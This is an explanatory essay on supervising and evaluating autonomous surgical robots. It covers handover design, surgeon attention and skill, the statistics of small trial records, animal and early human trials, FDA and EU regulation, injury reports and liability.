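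Expertise seems to help people take over from a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experts steered a mobile robot away from trouble, while novices intervened earlier and often sent it on detours. Hospitals should therefore test surgeons on taking over from a robot as well as on operating.

### What a handover message must contain

Driving research suggests that a plain alarm is not enough. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. Explicit requests to take over, early warnings and spoken guidance about where to look all helped.

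A message from a surgical robot should cover:

- what has stopped and what is still active, including what each arm is holding
- what the system is unsure about, and the evidence for the problem
- how urgent the decision is, for example how long the artery has been clamped
- what the surgeon can do next, and what would happen if nobody acted

For the kidney operation, the handover message might read: "Cutting stopped. Tumour may be 3 mm closer than shown. Left arm is holding the tumour. Artery clamped for 14 minutes. Take an ultrasound image or take control." The surgeon can read this in a few seconds, and that delay is safe only because the robot has already stopped cutting.

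Other information belongs in the briefing before surgery. *The robotic PIANO* lists the conditions in which each automated function may operate, the ways it can fail, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it.

The message also has to reach the rest of the team. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* points out that a surgeon at the console cannot see the patient, the robot and the staff clearly. Someone at the bedside may therefore be the first to notice that an arm is in the wrong place. In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, 88% of voters wanted the team to repeat aloud which arm must stay untouched. A robot could announce this over a loudspeaker and wait for confirmation before it released anything.

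### Attention, fatigue and skill

People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention. Most of the evidence comes from driving and aviation, but robotic surgery has a related problem. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that bedside staff can disengage when they have less to do because the surgeon controls more of the instruments. A surgeon who only supervises could disengage in the same way.

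Supervisors may also lose the skill they need in an emergency. Suppose a surgeon used to remove 100 kidney tumours a year and now supervises a robot that hands over 5% of them. The surgeon would operate only five times a year, always on a difficult case and usually taking over partway through. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* explains that practice matters because experienced surgeons can perform the technical steps with attention to spare, which helps them notice and correct errors. None of the experiments described here followed surgeons long enough to measure a loss of skill.

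However, automating minor tasks seems to make operating less tiring. In *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026), a camera that automatically framed the view reduced surgeons' mental workload during real keyhole operations. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* found that a task was faster and less mentally demanding when a tool sucked away blood by itself than when the tool was controlled by hand.

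In both cases the surgeon was still operating, so automating the camera and suction can reduce fatigue while keeping surgeons in practice and focused on the tissue. The evidence on fatigue does not show a need to automate the cutting as well, so that would have to be justified by better results or wider access. If robots take over the cutting, surgeons could keep up their skills by doing a set share of operations themselves and rehearsing takeovers in simulation.

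### Remote supervision and several robots at once

Supporters of surgical automation argue that it could bring operations to places without enough surgeons. The Robot Report quotes researchers at the University of California San Diego who argued this in July 2026, after they used teleoperated humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals. In one operation, two robots worked side by side under a remote surgeon's control. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot-human and robot-robot setups* adds that the robots needed recalibrating several times, which made the operations much longer than with existing surgical robots. Because a surgeon controlled the robots' movements, these experiments provide little evidence about supervising an autonomous robot from afar.

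Distance adds a communication delay to every stage of a handover that involves the surgeon. The robot must therefore detect a problem and reach a safe state without relying on the connection. A harder problem is that some emergencies need someone in the room to treat the patient by hand. Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026) warn in *When seconds matter* that even in ordinary robotic surgery, the surgeon's separation from the patient can delay life-saving treatment if the team is unprepared. All 42 voters in Ryan and colleagues' survey agreed that a suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to control bleeding before the console surgeon is ready. With a remote surgeon, someone on site would have to be able to do this and then finish the operation. Remote supervision could bring a specialist's judgement to a small hospital, but it could not safely replace every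 surgeon there.

Patients may also object to a remote surgeon. Every participant interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the operating. The American College of Surgeons also asks who would be accountable when the surgeon and patient are in different states or countries.

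One surgeon overseeing several robots would save more labour, but the robots could need help at the same time. Suppose a surgeon supervises four operations, each of which needs their full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot requests help, the chance that another operation already needs the surgeon is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. If each operation needs attention 10% of the time, the chance is 27%. Some requests, such as approving a plan, can wait, but the surgeon must deal with a bleeding kidney immediately.

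Better displays would help with monitoring. *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor* tested anaesthesia staff who watched several patients on one screen. After ten seconds, they could recall about four more vital signs when the screen showed animated figures instead of numbers and waveforms. But recalling vital signs is much easier than taking over a half-finished cut. A hospital that had one surgeon supervise several operations at once would have to stagger them so that only one artery was clamped at a time, and keep a second surgeon free for emergencies.

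## What evidence would justify operating on patients

An ethics committee, and usually a regulator, must accept that an autonomous robot is safe enough before anyone can try it on patients. The first evidence they see tends to be a few laboratory trials, often all successful.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each operation, and the operations are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

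p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For eight successes in eight attempts, the bound is about 31%. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Operations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For kidney tumours, the obvious benchmark is the 5.5% rate of positive margins that Kilmer and colleagues cite for real operations. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a robot would have to remove 53 tumours in a row with negative margins, or 85 tumours with only one positive margin. Showing that it meets the 1% limit would take 299 operations with no failures, or 473 with one.

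Even a good robot can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 2% would complete 53 operations without a failure only about a third of the time. The team therefore has to fix the number of operations, and the number of failures it will accept, before it starts. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the bound is no longer valid.

Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't lower the upper bound on how often operations fail. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* credits SRT-H with "100% accuracy" on eight gallbladders, with 17 tasks in each. If the tasks were independent, 136 tasks without a failure would put the upper bound at 2.2% per task. But a robot that failed 2.2% of tasks would fail at least one task in 31% of operations, which is the same bound that counting operations gives.

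### Why similar phantoms count for less

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh test. Two phantoms from the same mould are not, because a robot that succeeds on the first will probably succeed on the second. Statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of trials on each phantom design, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same design, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

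Kilmer and colleagues' eight successful phantoms came from four patients' scans, so m, the number of trials per patient, averages 2. If ρ, the correlation between trials on the same anatomy, were 0.5, the eight trials would count as about five independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 31% to 43%. If ρ were 1, they would count as four. The problem gets worse in larger tests. With 300 trials on ten designs, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective number to 77, so 300 successes would support an upper bound of about 4% instead of 1%. The correction is approximate, and the team would have to guess ρ. The remedy is to test more patients' anatomy rather than repeat trials on the same few.

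Testing on more phantoms cannot show how a robot would handle a condition that every phantom lacks. For example, a thousand successes on kidney phantoms without blood would provide no evidence about bleeding.

### STAR and the step to live animals

The best-documented comparison between phantoms and live animals comes from STAR, the bowel-sewing robot. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes how it operated through keyhole cuts.

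Fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue let the robot's camera track the tissue. When the tissue pauses between breaths, the robot measures its surface and proposes two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches in the corners. The operator chooses one. After each stitch the robot takes another image, and if a marker has moved more than 3 mm, it suggests a new plan. The operator can also stop the robot, adjust its position and repeat a stitch.

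| | Phantom bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot operations | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average correction by the operator | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Largest correction | 6.0 mm | 8.2 mm |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

The share of stitches that needed correcting rose from 17% in phantoms to 34% in animals. Saeidi and colleagues list causes that the phantoms could hardly have revealed: swollen tissue that didn't fit in the tool's jaw, gas leaking from the abdomen, differences in the animals' size, and the instrument bending against its entry port.

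The robot also had more human help in the pig operations. For safety, the operator fine-tuned its starting position and approved every firing of the needle, and the researchers lowered its speed limits. A surgeon had already cut the bowel and hung the two ends in position, and an assistant cleared away loose thread. STAR did the sewing, one part of an operation that took about four hours.

Saeidi and colleagues kept the pigs alive for a week and then examined the joins. The tissue had healed much as it had in a fifth pig, whose bowel a surgeon had sewn by hand. The surgeon took 26 minutes and placed 57% of 21 stitches correctly at the first attempt. With only one animal for comparison, these figures can't show that the robot is as good as a surgeon. The robot's joins also leaked at widely varying pressures, with an average of 0.69 pounds per square inch and a standard deviation of 0.59.

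Still, this is the kind of evidence that regulators need. The researchers counted every correction and reported the fall in performance.

### Newer tests on live animals

In the Hong Kong tests of 2025, a robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. These tests covered more kinds of task but have fewer reported figures. According to CUHK (2025), the AI system learned by trial and error in a simulator called SurRoL and then controlled a real robot without further training. It used only the surgical camera, with no markers on the tissue.

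MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery Performed by*, which relays the robot maker's account, adds that the robot operated on a pig of about 30 kg in a "supervised autonomy safety mode". Despite the headline, a test on one pig is not clinical validation. Neither account gives the number of attempts or how often the supervisor stepped in. Even a hundred successful clips in one animal would show little about how the robot would perform in another. CUHK calls the work pre-clinical and suggests that such a system could act as a surgeon's third hand, a much smaller claim than replacing the surgeon.

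In December 2025, MedBot's Toumai robot removed a pig's gallbladder under the control of an AI model. Firstpost reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the rest. Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, notes that no peer-reviewed paper had appeared and that the system was not approved for human use. The 12% of steps that needed a second attempt would be worrying if they included clipping or cutting. Quast also describes ARISE, a robot that injected the retina and its veins in live animals with a 100% success rate.

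Surgeons teleoperated the humanoid robots in the July 2026 operations, so the experiment provides no evidence that a robot can plan or make a cut by itself. It is relevant to cost and access. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, each robot weighs about 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for a typical surgical system, and held ordinary instruments through adapters. *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (American College of Surgeons, 2026) reports that even teleoperated use in patients is years away.

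### The first trials in people

A few robots have recently carried out parts of soft-tissue operations on patients. The clearest case is a repair of the aorta, the body's main artery. When a section of the aorta weakens and bulges, a surgeon can thread a stent graft, a folded fabric tube on a metal frame, up from the groin and open it inside the weak section. In *Unleashing the Potential* (2025), Liang, Song and colleagues programmed a robot to do much of this in four patients.

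Software measured each patient's arteries on a scan, and the surgeon used the measurements to set how far and how fast the robot should push each device. The robot moved the graft at 10 mm per second at first and 1 mm per second near the target. After every step it waited for the surgeon to press a button, and it stopped if it met more than 2 newtons of force. The surgeon loaded the devices by hand, brought each one to its starting point and threaded a wire into the graft's second leg.

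All four operations succeeded with no major complications, which by the formula above is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The patients had fairly simple anatomy, although one had an aortic neck 29.7 mm wide, and the researchers counted necks wider than 28 mm as difficult.

Liang and colleagues reported that automatic operation was faster than manual robotic control, but no randomised comparison shows how much of the difference came from the automation. Automatic operation took 128 minutes on average on 3D-printed models and 110 minutes in the new patients, while manual control took 180 minutes on average in four earlier patients.

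The robot moved distances that a surgeon had set, inside a tube that guided the device and resisted it when something was wrong. A kidney would provide neither the guidance nor the resistance. The trial is more useful as a model of how to begin, with a few suitable patients, approval of each step and a force limit that returns control to the surgeon.

In October 2025, surgeons used a robot called Polaris to remove cataracts, which are clouded lenses, from ten patients. Krader, in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, reports that surgeon Uday Devgan fully controlled the robot in five operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. Devgan reported no complications. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes the surgeon controlling the instruments and does not mention the robot acting alone. Neither account identifies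 which steps, if any, the robot did by itself, so the ten operations are poor evidence about autonomy. By June 2026 the robot also had a second arm working inside the eye, so the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

Some work on bone is further ahead. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that plans and places dental implants after jaw reconstruction while tracking the patient's head movements. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* reports that a research robot has autonomously cut away part of a vertebra, but only in cadavers.

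None of these human trials involved a learned policy that chose and made its own cuts in a soft organ. *From the operating room to the cloud*, an October 2026 review, still describes the evidence for AI performing surgical tasks as mostly preclinical.

### Testing in stages

The IDEAL framework, published in *The Lancet* in 2009 and later extended, sets out five stages for evaluating a new operation: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The last column below illustrates how a team might apply it to a kidney robot.

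| Stage | Purpose | Possible test of the kidney robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Test before any patient is involved | Phantoms from many patients, ex vivo kidneys with pumped blood, then live pigs |
| 1, idea | First use in a few patients | Small tumours far from large vessels, with the surgeon approving every cut |
| 2a, development | Refine the technique in tens of patients | Log each change to the software or instruments, and report every patient |
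| 2b, exploration | Settle the technique in several hospitals | Harder tumours and surgeons who did not build the robot |
| 3, assessment | Compare with standard treatment, usually in a randomised trial | Robot against surgeon on margins, complications and kidney function |
| 4, long-term study | Watch for rare and late harm | A registry of cancer recurrence and robot failures |

Stage 0 studies can be very small. The *ARRIVE Essential 10 Checklist* for a handheld neurosurgical robot records two sheep, no control group and no sample size calculation. That design is reasonable for testing whether surgeons can use a device at all, but it can't show how often the device causes harm.

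Stage 3 is much larger. If the surgeon and the robot both leave positive margins in 5.5% of patients, a trial would need about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the robot is at most two percentage points worse. If doctors and patients would accept a difference of five points, about 260 in each group would be enough. This is the only stage that tests what a patient would ask, whether they would do better with the surgeon, but teams may be tempted to skip it.

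The early stages also need stopping rules. For example, a team could agree to halt if three of the first 20 patients have positive margins. A robot as good as a surgeon would trigger that rule about 9% of the time, while one that left positive margins in 20% of patients would trigger it 79% of the time.

### What to record

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026, recommends that trials report how often people intervene and how often the robot stops for safety, along with task success. It also asks researchers to define the human's role and to report how the system behaves when it is uncertain. For the kidney robot, the record should include at least:

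- each override, with the rejected plan and the surgeon's reason
- near misses, such as a cut that passed within 1 mm of an artery
- each deferral, and how well the surgeon did after taking over
- the patient's margins, complications, kidney function and later scans

Surgeons' overrides are the most important evidence from a supervised trial, because supervision hides the robot's failures. If a surgeon rejects every dangerous plan, all the patients do well and the robot looks safe. A trial team could lay each rejected path over a scan of the removed specimen to estimate how many would have cut into a tumour.

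When the team evaluates the robot, it should also include the outcomes of patients handed over to surgeons, because a robot that hands over every difficult tumour will have an excellent record on the ones it keeps.

### When to loosen supervision

A robot's good record under supervision doesn't by itself justify removing the supervisor, because the record reflects the work of both. That decision has to be based on what the robot proposed before anyone corrected it.

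It also makes sense to decide step by step what the robot may do without prior approval. It could start with actions it can undo, such as holding tissue aside. For cuts, the team could ask independent surgeons to review the robot's proposals without telling them which ones the supervisor had approved. If they found no dangerous proposal in 299 different patients, the upper bound on the share of patients with one would be 1% at 95% confidence, assuming reviewers can recognise a dangerous plan. Whether 1% is low enough depends on what the cut could damage.

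A fall in how often supervising surgeons override the robot does not by itself show that the robot has improved, because the surgeons may have stopped looking closely. Airport baggage screeners can also become less attentive, so some screening machines test them by inserting fake images of weapons into scans. Hospitals could similarly test surgeons with deliberately bad plans, though only in simulated operations.

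Supervision should tighten again after a major software update, a move to a new hospital or an unexplained rise in overrides. After any of these, results from earlier patients may not predict how well the robot will operate on the next one.

### How the US regulates a changing robot

In the US, a company that wants to test a device posing a significant risk to patients needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and the approval of an ethics board. That permits a trial. To sell the device, the company has three main routes:

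- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval.** This is for the highest-risk class, class III, and the company must provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, normally including a clinical trial.

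Khanna and colleagues note that most of the surgical robots the FDA licensed over the past decade were class II (moderate risk), and suggest that more autonomous ones should perhaps be class III. They have a good case, because the 510(k) route relies on comparing a new device with one already on the market, and no cleared soft-tissue robot plans and makes its own cuts around a tumour. A company might cite the AquaBeam prostate robot, which came to market through the De Novo route in 2017, as a precedent, but the surgeon draws the boundaries of its cutting for each patient.

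Learned systems raise another difficulty because developers keep retraining them. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining the network that outlines the kidney so that it works with a new camera, provided the retrained network reaches a minimum score on a fixed set of test images. The plan should not cover removing the surgeon's approval before each cut, because that changes who makes the decision and would need new clinical evidence.

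### How the EU regulates it

Under the Medical Device Regulation, one of two overlapping EU laws, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices. The regulation puts a treatment device in class III, the highest risk class, if it includes a diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient, and gives closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that reads its own images and decides where to cut seems to fit that description, while a teleoperated one does not. The regulation generally requires a clinical investigation for class III devices.

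The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to such devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Hospitals must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

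These duties suit surgery in one respect, since requiring "a safe state" rules out a stop button that makes an arm let go of a bleeding artery. But the article sets no minimum time for the person to react. A robot could have a stop button, a trained supervisor and a clear display, and still cut through the margin before anyone could press the button. Regulators could close this gap by asking for measured takeover times as well as the design of the controls.

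### Where simulation can replace other tests

Regulators accept simulation for specific questions. In 2008, for example, the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Its virtual patients differ in how their bodies handle sugar and insulin. Developers still had to test their software on people afterwards.

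Surgery lacks a simulator with a comparable record. Blood sugar is one number that sensors can measure every few minutes, so researchers had plenty of real data to check the blood sugar model against. A kidney simulation has to predict how tissue changes shape, tears and bleeds, and few operations produce measurements of these. For now, simulation can justify leaving out some phantom tests, choosing the worst cases for animal tests and rejecting bad designs early, but it can't replace testing on the first patients.

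### What injury reports can prove

AI can contribute to an injury even when a surgeon holds every instrument. In February 2026, Reuters described reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi shows the surgeon the position of an instrument's tip on a scan of the patient's head. The maker added machine learning to it in 2021.

Before then, the device had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025, the agency had received reports of at least 100 more malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people had reportedly been injured. Many of the reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

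The rise in reports after 2021 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI caused the injuries. Reports to the FDA are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The totals also don't account for how often surgeons used the device. If they used it about twelve times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead to more reports. However, many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA, so the true number could be higher.

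Investigators could learn much more from the device's records if these included the position the system displayed, an independent measurement of the instrument's actual position, and the software version. They could then run the recorded cases through the old software and see whether the error disappears. If it does not, the cause may be poor registration, which misled surgeons long before anyone added AI. An autonomous robot should store these data from its first patient, because nobody can recreate them after an injury.

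### Who is responsible for an injury

Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon would be responsible if the kidney robot cut into a tumour and the cancer returned. They don't answer the question, but responsibility would depend on what went wrong.

A surgeon who approved a plan that visibly ran through the tumour, or who ignored a clear warning after the robot had stopped, may have been negligent. The hospital may be at fault if it skipped a calibration or had one surgeon supervise two operations in which arteries were clamped at the same time. If the software misclassified background as kidney and displayed a convincing but false model, the manufacturer is the natural defendant. More than one party can be at fault, and courts can divide the blame among them.

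In the US, premarket approval, the stricter route to market, could leave an injured patient with fewer claims against the manufacturer and more reason to sue the surgeon and hospital. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this approval blocks many claims under state law that a device's design was unsafe. It had earlier refused to give devices cleared through the 510(k) route the same broad protection.

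The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when it seems likely.

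The supervising surgeon's position is the hardest to settle. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The surgeon could easily become one, because the kidney robot's needle could cross the whole planned margin before the surgeon took over.

The surgeon chose to use the robot and knew its limits, and patients want one identifiable person to answer for their care. These are reasons to hold the surgeon responsible for their own decisions, such as selecting the patient, approving the plan and staying at the controls, but not for an error that began and ended before any competent person could have reacted. Blaming the surgeon for such an error would not make the next operation safer, since the surgeon can't react faster. The manufacturer can slow the needle or make the robot stop by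 itself, and the hospital can refuse to buy a robot with neither safeguard.
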